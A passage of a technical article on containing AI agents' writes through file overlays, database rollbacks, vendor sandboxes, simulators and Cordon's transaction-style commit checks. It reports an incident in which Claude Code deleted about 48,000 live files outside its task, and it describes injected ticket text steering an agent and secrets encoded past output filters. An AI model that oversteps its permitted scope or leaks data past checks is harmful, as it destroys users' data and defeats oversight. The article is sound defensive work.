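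If Cordon instead copied the folders but ignored changes to them, the agent could save its work with `git commit` and get the normal confirmation, but the next command would start from a fresh copy without the commit. Chen and colleagues do not measure how often either problem occurs. An operator can find out by running the project's usual commands with and without the host and comparing the output.

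### One view for every tool

*Ghost Mode*, an open-source MCP proxy, shows what happens when tools do not share their virtual files. It lets people see what an agent would do without letting the agent change anything. It identifies writes by the names of the tools, including any that begin with `create_`, `delete_` or `send_`, and reports success without executing them. For an email, it only fakes success, but for a file, it also keeps the new contents in memory and returns them if the agent reads the file back through the proxy.

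If an agent writes `fix.py` through the file tool, it can read the file back and find it correct. But if it then runs `python3 fix.py` in the shell, Python reports that no such file exists, because the file is only in the proxy's memory. Given these contradictory results, the agent might write the file again, look for a disk fault, or conclude that somebody is testing it. *Ghost Mode* lists this inconsistency among its known limitations and recommends the program for checking individual tool calls rather than for work where the agent builds something and then runs it.

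All tools that can reach the same data should share one view of it, because a shared store requires no copying between tools. If each tool has its own store, the host has to copy every write to all the other stores before it replies to the agent, so that they stay consistent. With *n* tools, this requires *n*(*n* − 1) copy routes, or 20 for five tools, and one missing route is enough to produce a contradiction.

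A program started from the shell opens files through the operating system and cannot access a proxy's memory. The shared view must therefore be a filesystem that the operating system uses, as in AgentFS and YoloFS, or the host must write its virtual files to disk before each command, as Cordon does.

The simplest way to follow the rule is to start the entire harness inside the overlay, so that its built-in file tools and its shell use the same files. Turso also lets a person join the agent's session from a second terminal and see the same files. An MCP server started outside the session would still read and change the real files.

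### Would an overlay have saved 48,218 files?

The September 2026 accident, in which Claude Code emptied a test copy and deleted a developer's live files with it, is useful for comparing these designs. All accounts of it depend on a single Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes as deleted, so outsiders cannot check the details.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent had completed 10 of 11 repair jobs before it cleared the test copy. It reached the live files through Windows junctions, which are folders that lead to another folder on the same machine. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a Python script that was meant not to follow symbolic links. Junctions are a different kind of link, so the script followed them and deleted 55,550 files. Git kept a list of 7,221 file paths but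 could no longer restore their contents.

Nobody has replayed the accident with an overlay in place, but the designs allow a prediction for each.

| Protection | Likely outcome for the live files |
|---|---|
| Overlay on the whole filesystem, as in YoloFS | They survive, because YoloFS only records the deletions |
| Overlay on the working folder, with most other places read-only, as in AgentFS | They survive, unless they are in a folder that AgentFS leaves writable |
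| Overlay on the working folder and nothing else | They are lost if the links lead outside that folder |
| Temporary copy with writes blocked elsewhere, as in Cordon | They survive, because the script can delete only what is in the copy |
| Claude Code's own undo feature | They are lost |

The third row matters most because it repeats the developer's mistake. An overlay that covers one folder is no safer than his test copy unless something else blocks writes outside that folder.

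Claude Code's undo feature would not have helped because the agent deleted the files from the command line. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* reports that, according to Claude Code's documentation, the feature covers only changes made with the tool's own editing tools. An earlier version of the YoloFS paper by Zhong and colleagues describes the same limit in Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot.

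An overlay would very probably have held back the deletions, provided it covered both ends of every link. However, the developer could not have installed YoloFS, because it runs on Linux and the accident happened on Windows. He would also have needed a readable summary before approving the changes, because a list of 55,550 deletions is too long to read line by line. A summary by folder would have shown 48,218 of them in the folder he had told the agent to leave alone.

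### Rolling back a database transaction

A file overlay usually can't protect a database, because most databases run as separate servers. The agent sends a query to the server, and the server changes its own files, which are outside the overlay. SQLite is an exception, since a program that uses it opens the database file directly.

Databases have their own mechanism, the transaction, which is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The host can run all the agent's queries in one transaction and cancel it at the end (a rollback). During the run, the agent sees ticket 5121 as resolved, but the shop's clerks still see it as open. The replies are also realistic because they come from the real database. For example, if the agent enters a status that does not exist, it gets the real error message.

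However, a transaction belongs to one connection. If the agent changes the ticket through an MCP tool and then checks it with a database program in the shell, the program opens a second connection and reads the old status. This is the same failure of coherence as in Ghost Mode. The host can avoid it by sending all the agent's queries through a single connection, but the queries then have to run one at a time.

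The agent's own programs may also use transactions, and a "commit" from one of them would make all the writes so far permanent. The host has to catch that command and set a savepoint instead, a point inside the transaction that it can return to. In PostgreSQL databases, the host also needs a savepoint before each query, because after an error the database rejects every further query until the host returns to a savepoint. The host has to refuse some commands. In MySQL databases, for example, changing the structure of a table automatically commits the open transaction, which would make the agent's virtual writes real.

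### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores the rows that the agent changed, but it does not undo everything that happened during the run.

A changed row stays locked until the transaction ends. A clerk can still read ticket 5121, but if she tries to update it, her program waits for the agent to finish. Most transactions last a fraction of a second, but an agent's run may last half an hour. If the agent changes 30 tickets and keeps each one locked for 20 minutes, and clerks update each ticket about once every ten hours, then on average one update per run has to wait (30 × 1/3 × 1/10). If the clerk's program times out before the agent finishes, her update is lost, so the agent can affect the real system even if its own changes are never committed.

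A rollback does not reset counters either. Databases often number new records from a sequence, and PostgreSQL does not return a used number to the sequence, because another user may already have taken the next one. If the agent creates refund 901 and the host rolls it back, the next real refund is number 902. Most shops can ignore the gap, but if the records are invoices, an auditor may ask about the missing number.

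A trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when a record changes, can do the most harm. Suppose the shop has a trigger that calls an email service whenever a ticket is marked resolved. The email goes out during the transaction, and a later rollback can reopen the ticket but not recall the email. A safer trigger adds a row to a table of outgoing messages, which a separate program sends later. That program cannot see the row until the transaction commits, so a rollback removes the message before it is sent. The operator should check the triggers on every table the agent can change for calls to outside services.

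### Working on a branch

Some databases can create a copy-on-write branch, which works like a file overlay with smaller units. A database stores its data in pages, blocks of a few kilobytes each. A new branch shares all its pages with the original. When the agent changes a record, the database writes a new version of that page for the branch and leaves the original unchanged. Creating a branch is therefore quick and takes little extra space, even if the database is large.

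| | Transaction that the host rolls back | Copy-on-write branch |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that see the agent's writes | Those using the same connection | All tools connected to the branch |
| Effect on the clerks' work | Updates to the same records have to wait | None from locks |
| The clerks' later changes | Usually visible to the agent | Missing from the branch |
| Record numbers | The real sequence skips the agent's numbers | Both copies may issue the same number |
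| Triggers that call outside services | Make real calls | Make real calls, unless the operator blocks them |
| After a lost connection | The database discards the agent's writes | The agent's writes remain |
| Applying the changes | The host commits the transaction | The host must repeat the changes on the original |

A branch suits long tasks better because the shell, the MCP tools and the agent's own programs can all reach it at its address, and because it does not make the clerks wait. The agent's programs can also commit normally, since their commits affect only the branch.

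The branch's main weakness is that it becomes outdated. If the agent works for three hours, the clerks may have closed some of the tickets it is still answering. Record numbers can also clash. If the agent's refund is number 901 in the branch and another customer's refund is number 901 in the original, the host can't simply copy the agent's new records into the original.

Triggers are still dangerous on a branch, because the branch copies them along with the data. The trigger that emails customers has the same address for the email service and possibly a working key. The safer kind of trigger, which puts messages in a table to be sent later, can also lead to real emails. The agent's changes commit on the branch, so if somebody connects the sending program to it for a realistic test, the program will email real customers. The operator should block the branch's connections to outside services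 before the agent starts. A branch also contains real customers' names and addresses, so it needs the same access rules as the original.

A transaction is simpler for a change that takes a few seconds and uses a single tool, and the host can commit it without repeating any work. A branch is usually better for a test or a long task, even though the operator has to prepare it first.

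## Virtual writes to outside services

The shop's helpdesk company and payment provider keep their records on their own machines. The shop can request a ticket or a list of payments, but it can't run the provider's program or branch the provider's database as it can its own. A host that virtualises the 40-dollar refund therefore has to work out what the provider would have replied.

The effects of a refund, unlike those of a file operation, depend on the provider's rules, such as whether it returns its fee and which messages it sends. The provider can change these rules at any time.

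A virtual write gets no reply from the outside service, so developers produce one with a vendor's test account, recorded replies, a simulator written in code, or a language model that imitates the tool. A host could also combine the agent's virtual writes with live data from the real service.

### A vendor's test account

In a test account, often called a sandbox, the vendor's own program computes the reply to each write. The operator opens the account, fills it with suitable records and gives the host the test key instead of the live one. The host executes the agent's writes there, and the operator restores the starting records before the next run.

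Stripe, a payment company, offers such accounts. According to Stripe's *Sandboxes*, card networks and payment providers do not process payments created in one. The support agent could refund the lamp there and get Stripe's own confirmation, or Stripe's error message if it tried to refund the same payment twice.

A sandbox's rules are mostly right, but its data may be missing. Zendesk, which sells helpdesk software, copies up to 10,000 tickets into a sandbox, along with their customers and the shop's automatic rules. Freshservice's *Know all about data copied during Sandbox creation* explains that its helpdesk product copies most settings and workflows but no tickets, so a tester has to write some. Different vendors' sandboxes are also unconnected. The customer's complaint may be in the helpdesk's sandbox, but the payment provider's sandbox won't contain her two charges until the tester creates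 them.

Sandboxes can also follow different rules from live services. Amazon's *Differences between environments* explains that Amazon Pay cancels an authorised charge after 30 days in live use but after two days in the sandbox. Developers also can't trigger the screens that a buyer sees after a declined payment in the sandbox. At Griffin, a bank, some of the simulated data from checks on new customers always indicates success, according to Griffin's *Are there any limitations on the sandbox?* An agent tested there may never encounter a customer who fails them. GitLab, a software company, warns staff who use its Zendesk sandbox that rate limits may differ from production and that some integrations may not work.

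A sandbox can still have real effects. Zendesk deactivates the webhooks it copies into a sandbox, which send data to other systems when something happens in the helpdesk. A tester who reactivates them for realism reconnects the sandbox to those systems. The tester should also use a decoy customer to check whether the copied rules send email. Stripe's older test mode shares settings with the live account (Stripe, *Testing use cases*), so an agent that changes a setting in a test might change it for real customers. Stripe's newer sandboxes have separate settings, though the tester has to add some by hand, such as email domains (Stripe, *Sandbox settings*).

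Parallel tests need several sandboxes. Stripe allows up to five, according to its *Test your integration*, so a tester with 20 simultaneous runs would have to put several runs in the same sandbox. The host would then have to keep their records apart.

### Recorded replies

Once a service's replies have been recorded, replaying them requires no account with the vendor. The open-source program agrepl makes a recording by running the agent behind a proxy that captures all its web traffic, including its exchanges with the language model. To replay the run, agrepl starts the agent again, computes a key from each request and returns the reply recorded under that key. The replay has no access to the outside network, but the recording run does, so a refund made while recording moves real money unless the tester records it in a sandbox.

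*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports 100% fidelity in 250 replays of five workloads and a 98.3% cut in the median time per step, as measured by agrepl's own developer. The task was easy because agrepl also replays the model's recorded text, so the agent makes the same calls as before and each call has a recorded match. The result supports using agrepl to reproduce a bug, but it does not show how well recorded replies work for an agent that does something new.

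To test a changed agent, the tester has to run the model again, and the model may make its calls in a different order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that used to look up a submission before a policy but now looks up the policy first. A replay in fixed order would return the submission when the agent asked for the policy. The proposed remedy is to choose each reply based on the call's arguments and the simulated state of the session. The developer also has to decide which differences between calls to ignore. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that the order of the fields in a request may not matter, but a changed account identifier usually does.

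Writes are harder to handle because they can make later recorded replies wrong. *Chronicle* (2026) lets a developer run some of an agent's calls live and take the rest from a recording. A recorded reply is faithful only if it depends solely on the call's recorded input, which rules out replies that depend on a clock or a database. For example, if the agent virtually closes ticket 5121 and requests the list of open tickets again, a lookup by arguments returns the old list with 5121 still open, which makes the virtual write a faked success. Recording more runs would help only a little, because ten tickets that can each be open or closed give 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists, and the recordings contain only those that occurred.

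*Repair or Resample?* (2026) replays a recorded result only if the request's content and its position in the run both match the recording. This strict check prevents wrong matches, but the recording cannot supply a reply once the agent departs from the recorded run.

*Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026) treats three kinds of call differently. For settled data, such as last month's refunds, the test sets the clock back. For current data, such as today's open tickets, it freezes the reply. For a write, it starts from a known state, lets the agent act in a sandbox and grades the resulting state. If the agent read the frozen ticket list again after a write, the list would still need an overlay to show the change.

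*Firefly* (2026) allows looser matches. A language model compares the agent's call with similar recorded ones. It returns a recorded reply unchanged if the calls mean the same, and writes a new reply if they differ in a minor detail, such as the file format. Of the replies that reached the agent, 78.9% were byte-for-byte copies of real output, but a copied reply can still be wrong for the call if the model misjudged the match.

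### A simulator written in code

A simulator, unlike a recording, can keep track of changes. Its developer defines the records, such as customers and payments, and writes a function for each tool. The function takes the current state of the records and a call, and returns the new state and a reply. The refund tool's function would check that the payment exists and hasn't been refunded, mark it as refunded, lower the shop's balance and return a confirmation.

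Fixed replies are a simpler alternative. Mirage, an early-stage open-source tool, intercepts an agent's web requests, checks them against written rules and returns replies from a configuration file. In its bundled example, an agent submits a bid of 99,999 although the limit is 10,000, and Mirage flags the violation. This can catch a forbidden call before a developer ships a new version of the agent, but if the agent later looked up its bid, a fixed reply would not show it.

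Documentation alone is a poor basis for a simulator, because it often leaves out error cases. For *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built theirs from observed behaviour. People wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them on test accounts. A language model then altered the calls to provoke errors, for example by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory arguments. The researchers ran these too and gave the results to a model, which wrote the simulator in Python.

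In a test on 50 real interactions with Lark, a workplace platform, half of which had failed, the simulator matched Lark's outcome (success or failure) in 47 cases (94%). A simulator built from documentation alone matched it in 29 (58%) and rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls. With only 50 cases, the better simulator's true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. If each call independently had a 94% chance of matching, 20 calls in a row would all match only 29% of the time (0.94^20).

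Wang and colleagues aimed to show that their simulators were indistinguishable from the real tools, but their measurements do not establish this. The simulated replies scored 0.74 against the real ones on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1. The researchers also reconstructed the correct starting state for each case, which was a fair way to test the simulator's logic but left out the errors that can accumulate over a long run. Comparing the simulator with the vendor's test account can reveal those errors, and the tester should repeat the comparison when the vendor changes its service.

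### A language model as the tool

A language model can make up a reply for any tool that has a description, so the developer doesn't have to program a simulation of each service. ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, was an early example that used one model to imitate the tools another model called. This let researchers look for dangerous behaviour without building the tools.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, now includes a similar feature. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, the simulator first checks whether a configured tool has a prepared reply or error that fits the call, such as "Payment declined". If it finds none, a model writes the reply, using the tool's declared format and a store of the identifiers created in the session. The agent can then look up an order it has created, but gets an error if it looks up an order that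 nobody created. The support agent might therefore get "not found" for real ticket 5121 unless the developer supplies a snapshot of the tickets.

Only the prepared replies are the controlled, deterministic responses promised in the documentation. The random seed fixes whether a prepared reply is used, but not what the model writes. Google marks the feature as experimental and gives no measurements of its accuracy.

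ToolSimulator, part of the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, never runs the body of the function it replaces. According to Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, a language model writes each reply from the tool's format, the agent's arguments, a description of the starting state and the history of earlier calls. Tools that work on the same data can share a history. ToolSimulator can also check that a reply matches a required format, which catches a missing amount but not an incorrect one.

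Strands Agents' developers claim that this keeps the shared state consistent in their *ToolSimulator*. By default, though, the history keeps only the last 20 calls, a limit that users can raise. If the agent refunds the lamp and then makes 20 more calls through tools that share the history, the refund drops out, and the payment list may again show two charges and no refund. The developers report no test of how consistent the replies are, and sensibly advise adding some tests on the live API for the most important tasks.

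*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models imitate tools. It tested seven models on 400 cases from 167 simulated environments. Each case contained the complete state before a call, the call and the tool's code, and the model had to predict the reply and every change to the state. The models got the resulting state right 99 to 100% of the time on average when nothing should change, but in only 10 to 23% of cases when something should. Switching on the models' reasoning mode raised the second range only to 19 to 25%.

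Accuracy fell as the number of changes rose. In a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes, the models got 53 to 81% right with one change, 22 to 39% with two and 1 to 6% with five. A refund that changes the payment's status, its refunded amount, the shop's balance and the list of refunds would count as about four changes, and the models got 11 to 19% of the four-change cases right.

Under the strict scoring, one wrong field made the whole update wrong, and no model could predict a time that the tool read from the clock. Ordinary code could fill in such values, so the scores understate what a well-designed simulator could achieve. The tested models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also no longer the newest. But strict scoring does not explain all the errors. One call added three wildlife observations made more than 11 days apart. One model rejected them as duplicates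 made within a minute, and three others rejected valid latitudes.

The reply is often correct even when the resulting state is wrong. For four of the models, this happened in 50 to 64% of the cases with at least three changes and a wrong resulting state. The agent would see a normal confirmation and discover the error only later, or never. It is therefore safer to keep the state in ordinary code and use the model only for text, such as the wording of a customer's note.

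Generated replies may still be good enough for a rough score. *Gecko* (2026) had a language model judge whether an agent had completed its tasks. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with tools simulated by a model, and it recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases. The loss may be so much smaller than Liu and colleagues' results suggest because a judge of the whole task can overlook small errors in the state.

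### Calls with no prepared reply

An agent will eventually make a call that the simulation's developer did not foresee. A tool host should refuse such a call, but some of these systems let it through.

| System | What happens to an unforeseen call |
|---|---|
| ADK | The real tool runs if the tool is not in the simulator's configuration |
| *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* | A call outside the prepared data reaches live data, and the test does not flag it |
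| agrepl | The call cannot reach the real service, because the replay has no outside network access |
| *Firefly* | The agent gets a tool error if the call is unlike every recorded one |
| Mirage | The request counts as "unmatched", a separate result from a broken rule |

ADK's default suits a developer who wants to simulate one tool and run the others. It is dangerous for containment because the name in the configuration must match the tool's name exactly. A developer who types `issue_refunds` for a tool named `issue_refund` would leave the real refund tool active. The run should therefore have no live credentials for writes, whichever simulator it uses.

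Returning an error for an unmatched call is safer than making the real call. Testers should still count unmatched calls separately, as Mirage does, because the agent may only have found a sensible new way to look up a payment.

### An overlay on live reads

A host can also let the real service answer the agent's reads, then edit the answers to include the agent's virtual writes. The closest published work seems to be *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026), which does this for an application's own database. Each table has a second table for the rows the agent has changed. A view, which is a stored query that programs can read like a table, merges the two. The database can then filter, sort and count the merged rows as usual.

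The shop can't install a view in the helpdesk company's database. By the time the host receives a list of tickets, the helpdesk has already filtered them, sorted them and cut the list into pages. The host has to redo that work with the agent's changes included. It keeps a list of the records the agent has deleted, the fields it has changed and the records it has created, and answers a request for a list in five steps:

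1. Fetch the real answer, with as many further pages as the later steps need.
2. Remove the records that the agent has deleted.
3. Patch the records that the agent has changed, and drop any that no longer match the query.
4. Insert the created records that match the query, along with any real ones that match only because the agent changed them.
5. Sort the records in the order the agent requested, cut the list into pages again, correct the total and return the requested page.

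Let *T* be the real total. Let *a* be the number of real matches that the agent's writes remove from the list, *b* the number of other real records that its changes bring in, and *c* the number of created records that match. The correct total is

*T*′ = *T* − *a* + *b* + *c*.

With *s* records per page and *a* removals, the host needs at most the first *ks* + *a* real records to fill page *k*, because each removal can pull one more record forward.

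### Twenty-five open tickets

Suppose the helpdesk has 25 open tickets, numbered 1 to 25 from newest to oldest, and returns them in that order in pages of ten. The agent virtually closes tickets 3, 7 and 14, then creates two open tickets, A and B. Closing a ticket changes it rather than deleting it, so the host drops the three tickets in step 3, when their new status no longer matches the query.

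| | Real reply | Closed tickets merely removed | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page one | 1–10 | 1, 2, 4–6, 8–10 (eight tickets) | B, A, 1, 2, 4–6, 8–10 (ten tickets) |
| Page two | 11–20 | 11–13, 15–20 (nine) | 11–13, 15–21 (ten) |
| Page three | 21–25 | 21–25 (five) | 22–25 (four) |
| Total stated in the reply | 25 | 25 | 24 |

With removal alone, the agent gets eight tickets on a page that should hold ten, and a total of 25. If it reads all three pages, it finds only 22 tickets, and the two it created are missing. The correct total is 25 − 3 + 0 + 2 = 24.

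The total can be wrong even if page one is right. Ticket 14 is on the second real page, so a host that checked only the first would find two closed tickets and calculate 25 − 2 + 2 = 25. The host has to check every changed record against the query, including those on other pages, and it needs each record's current real status. If a clerk has meanwhile closed ticket 14 for real, the helpdesk's own total has fallen to 24. Subtracting all three virtual closures would then give 24 − 3 + 2 = 23 instead of the correct 24.

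The sort order determines which real pages the host needs for the tickets themselves. Here, A and B fill the two gaps on page one. If the list were sorted by priority instead and the new tickets came last, the host would have to move tickets 11 and 12 up from page two.

These extra requests count towards the shop's rate limit. A request for page 50 could require the host to fetch 50 real pages, unless it has saved the earlier ones or can work out how far its changes have shifted the list. Some services return an opaque marker for the next page instead of a page number, so the host has to issue its own markers and record the position each one stands for.

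The host should store only the fields the agent changed. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* copies the whole row, so the agent doesn't see a clerk's later edits to that row. If the host stores only the agent's change to the status of ticket 3, a clerk's new comment on the ticket appears in the agent's next read, while the status remains "closed". If the clerk changes the status too, the host should keep showing the agent its own value and record the conflict for the reviewer.

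Other reads are harder to correct than a list with a simple filter. If the agent searches for "double charge", the host can find those words in ticket A but can't tell where the helpdesk's search engine would rank it. The host can correct an average response time only if it knows how many tickets the average covers, and to correct a median, it needs the individual times.

### What the overlay cannot compute

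An overlay knows what the agent asked for, but the service's response also depends on rules and people outside the host.

| Missing result | Example | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned identifier | The helpdesk gives a new ticket its number | A temporary number that cannot clash with a real one |
| Tax | The provider adds tax to the invoice for a replacement lamp, based on the customer's address | The same invoice in the provider's test account |
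| Automation | A helpdesk rule sends every refund ticket to the accounts team | A copy of the rule in the host |
| Permission error | The agent's account may read a ticket but not close it | A test account with the same permissions |
| Duplicate error | A customer record with the same email address already exists | A search of the live records before the host replies |
| A person's answer | The customer confirms her new address | A reply written by the tester or a simulated customer |

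The substitutes are approximate. A search for duplicates misses records that the agent's account isn't allowed to see, but the service may still reject a new record because it duplicates one of them. The test account may have last year's tax settings. A copied automation rule becomes outdated when someone edits the original.

If the host gives ticket A the temporary number 900001, the agent may put that number in an email, a file name and a note on another ticket. When the operator releases the writes, the helpdesk may assign 5304 instead. The host then has to replace the number everywhere the agent used it, which is difficult if the agent wrote "the ticket ending in 001".

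The host cannot get the customer's answer from the service, however much data the service provides. If the agent emails her to ask where to send the replacement lamp, the message stays in the outbox and she never reads it. Griffin's sandbox has a similar gap, since it cannot send company directors the emails that ask them to prove their identity. The host can leave the inbox empty, which is accurate but may stop the task, or it can supply an invented answer, which the rest of the run will then depend on.

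### Choosing a method

| Method | Fidelity | Cost | Repeatability | Risk of a real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test account | Mostly the vendor's own rules, but often incomplete data | Setup and reset for each vendor | Good if the operator can restore the data | Low, but shared settings and active webhooks can cause one |
| Recorded replies | Exact for repeated calls, often wrong after a new write | Low once the recording exists | Very high | None in a replay without network access, but recording a write executes it |
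| Coded simulator | Good for behaviour that the developer has modelled | High to build and maintain, low to run | High | None if it has no credentials or network access |
| Language model | Plausible replies, unreliable state | Little setup, then a model call for each reply | Low | None if every tool is simulated, but high if unlisted tools run for real |
| Overlay on live reads | Real data, with guesses where the service applies its own rules | Code for each kind of read, and extra requests | Low, because the live data changes | A write that the host mistakes for a read executes |

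These ratings follow mainly from how the methods work, since no study has compared all five on the same tasks.

A coded simulator that starts from a frozen copy of the tickets and payments is the best choice for repeated tests of the support agent, if the shop can afford to build one. Regularly comparing the simulator with the vendors' test accounts would show where it is outdated. A small shop could use the test accounts directly, though it would have to fill them with test data.

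In deployment, the agent needs current data. If another customer opens a ticket about the lamp while the agent is drafting its apology, a recording or simulator won't include the new ticket, but an overlay will show it on the next read.

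## Holding, releasing and undoing writes in deployment

After a test, the operator can discard every virtual write. In deployment, a customer who is owed a 40-dollar refund has to receive it, so the host must eventually send the refund to the payment provider, and after that nobody can discard it. The host therefore needs a procedure for deciding which writes become real and a plan for handling those that turn out to be wrong.

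### Prepare, validate, release or abort

Hosts can borrow the procedure from databases. While the agent works, the host prepares the agent's writes by keeping file changes in an overlay and external effects in the outbox. When the agent finishes, the host validates the whole set against its rules and may also ask a person. It then either releases the set or aborts by deleting the overlay and cancelling everything in the outbox.

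Before release, aborting works equally well for files and emails. After release, the host can still restore a file, because it controls the folder and can keep the old version, but it can't remove an email from a customer's inbox. Its only control over an external effect is to delay it, so any check that could prevent the effect has to happen during the delay.

Chen and colleagues built Cordon, which keeps an agent's file changes in a separate copy of the workspace, around this sequence. Cordon treats a whole task as one transaction, even if the task takes many calls and several attempts. Its rule for committing a transaction *T* is

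commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

*C* is the set of constraints at that moment, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. *E* is the set of external effects, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the task satisfies the constraints, every external effect is still in the outbox, and it can still restore every local change. Cordon uses the current constraints, so a permission the operator has since withdrawn no longer counts.

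### Tracing a secret through several calls

Cordon validates the task as a whole because steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. In Chen and colleagues' main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain an API key, summarises the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a Slack message for the on-call engineers. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are both normal, but the message may contain the key.

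To detect this, Cordon records the lineage of each tool result by giving the result an identifier and linking it to any later call that uses it in a command, a file or a message. Before release, Cordon follows the links back from each item in the outbox. Here they lead from the Slack message to the summary and then to the log, so Cordon can block the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.

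Chen and colleagues give a general argument for keeping such records. If a harmless run and a harmful run look identical in the part of an agent's activity that a defence can see, the defence must treat them alike and so gets one of them wrong. For example, a filter that reads only outgoing text may receive the same 40 characters whether they are an encoded key or a harmless build number. A defence with access to the lineage could distinguish the two.

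Lineage is hardest to record when information passes through the model. A program outside the model can list everything the model has read, but it can't observe which texts influenced a particular sentence. If it links each message to everything on the list, a single log containing a key will block all later messages, but if it links only the uses it can observe, it may miss paraphrased information. Chen and colleagues therefore present lineage as evidence for the commit decision and do not claim to prove noninterference.

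### The outbox and the commit manifest

Each entry in Cordon's outbox records the destination, the content and its lineage, whether the agent has the necessary authority, and whether Cordon has released the effect. It also contains an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request.

After validation succeeds, but before changing anything real, Cordon writes a commit manifest listing the planned file changes, deletions and external effects. It can then apply the file changes together, but it must send the external effects one at a time and record each one. If the machine crashes partway, the manifest shows the planned changes, and Cordon's response depends on how far the transaction had got.

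| Stage at the crash | What Cordon does on restart |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that any command ran | Aborts |
| Running commands, with incomplete records | Asks a person to review it, since it cannot prove how far the commands got |
| Validating | Validates again |
| Manifest written, commit unfinished | Completes the commit if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |
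| Committed or aborted | Leaves it alone, apart from unfinished outbox entries |

Effects that were waiting in the outbox stay there, and cancelled effects stay cancelled. Cordon resends an effect it had already sent only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the effect for investigation or compensation.

### The nine invariants

Chen and colleagues define nine invariants, conditions that every committed transaction must satisfy. The violations below apply them to the support agent.

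| | Condition | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | No secret, or anything derived from one, reaches an unauthorised destination | The agent emails a customer a summary of a log that contains the payment key |
| I2 | Untrusted input cannot justify a sensitive local change unless validation allows it | A sentence in a customer's ticket leads the agent to rewrite the refund rules |
| I3 | External effects stay in the outbox until the transaction commits | An apology goes out while the agent is still checking the payments |
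| I4 | An abort, refusal, timeout or rollback restores all reversible state | A rejected run leaves a changed price list behind |
| I5 | The transaction includes every operation with a side effect, or Cordon records a boundary violation | A plugin posts in the shop's chat and leaves no entry |
| I6 | The agent's authority stays within the task's purpose, resources, destinations and time | The agent uses its permission for the lamp to refund a chair |
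| I7 | Lineage survives every transformation of the data | Cordon loses track of a key once the agent has encoded it |
| I8 | A person's approval covers one action, one destination and one period | Monday's approval of an email lets a different one out on Tuesday |
| I9 | Decisions, approvals, violations and recoveries leave a lasting record | Nobody can find out who approved a refund |

I5 is weaker than containment because it allows Cordon either to reject a tool whose effects it cannot observe or to let the tool run and record the violation. The record helps an investigator, but it does not prevent effects such as a message being sent, so a host that must guarantee containment has to reject the call.

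None of the nine conditions requires the outside world to be unchanged since the agent read it. A refund can satisfy all of them and still be wrong because someone else has already refunded the customer. Cordon records what the agent read, so a developer could add that condition.

### Cordon's 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows they built themselves, each containing one harmful effect. The workflows combine nine kinds of existing defence, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An agent with no protection committed the harmful effect in all 45 workflows, while Cordon stopped it in all 45. The existing defences, which Chen and colleagues adapted for the test, stopped 14 effects before commit, detected five only afterwards and missed 26.

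In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout problem runs a helper command that also adds a line to the machine's remote-login settings. A defence that checks only the command has no basis for blocking it, but Cordon runs the command in its copy of the workspace and detects the changed file. In another workflow, a sandbox allows a cleanup command because it stays inside the permitted folder. Cordon counts the deletions and aborts because they exceed its limit.

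The comparison of 45 with 14 may overstate Cordon's advantage in practice. The 14 is the total for nine existing defences, each tested separately on only five workflows. A company that used several together would probably stop more. The same people also chose the risks, wrote the rules and adapted the rival defences. Even if the 45 workflows were a random sample of real risks, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 6.4% (1 − 0.05^(1/45)). The result is good evidence that checking a whole task can catch harm that single-call checks miss, but not that Cordon will catch nearly all such harm elsewhere.

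A host that blocked everything would also have scored 45, so Chen and colleagues checked Cordon's effect on harmless work by running parts of two standard benchmarks. Frequent false alarms would have lowered the agent's success rate. On τ-bench, which includes customer-service tasks, the rate was 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, it was 100% both with and without Cordon.

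In a separate experiment on rollback, Chen and colleagues scripted five tasks in which the agent takes a bad step. They undid the step with either Cordon or Git commands, running 15 trials with each method, and checked whether the work could continue.

| Method | Median rollback | Median for the whole recovery | Differences left behind (median) | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
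| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The 4.17 milliseconds cover only the rollback. The whole recovery, which includes running the bad step and checking the result, took longer with Cordon than with Git, because Cordon does most of its bookkeeping in advance. Cordon's advantage is that the work could always continue afterwards. Git left untracked files behind, and even the most thorough Git method failed to restore changed file permissions.

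On the 45 workflows, Cordon reduced mean task time by about a quarter, excluding the wait for approval, mostly because it stopped harmful runs early. Harmless tasks would not get that benefit. Cordon's own work took 22 to 23% of the measured time, which is a better guide to its overhead. With the wait included and every request approved, mean task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. The approvals followed fixed policies, so these times do not measure how long a person would take to decide.

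### Proposing and writing on GitHub

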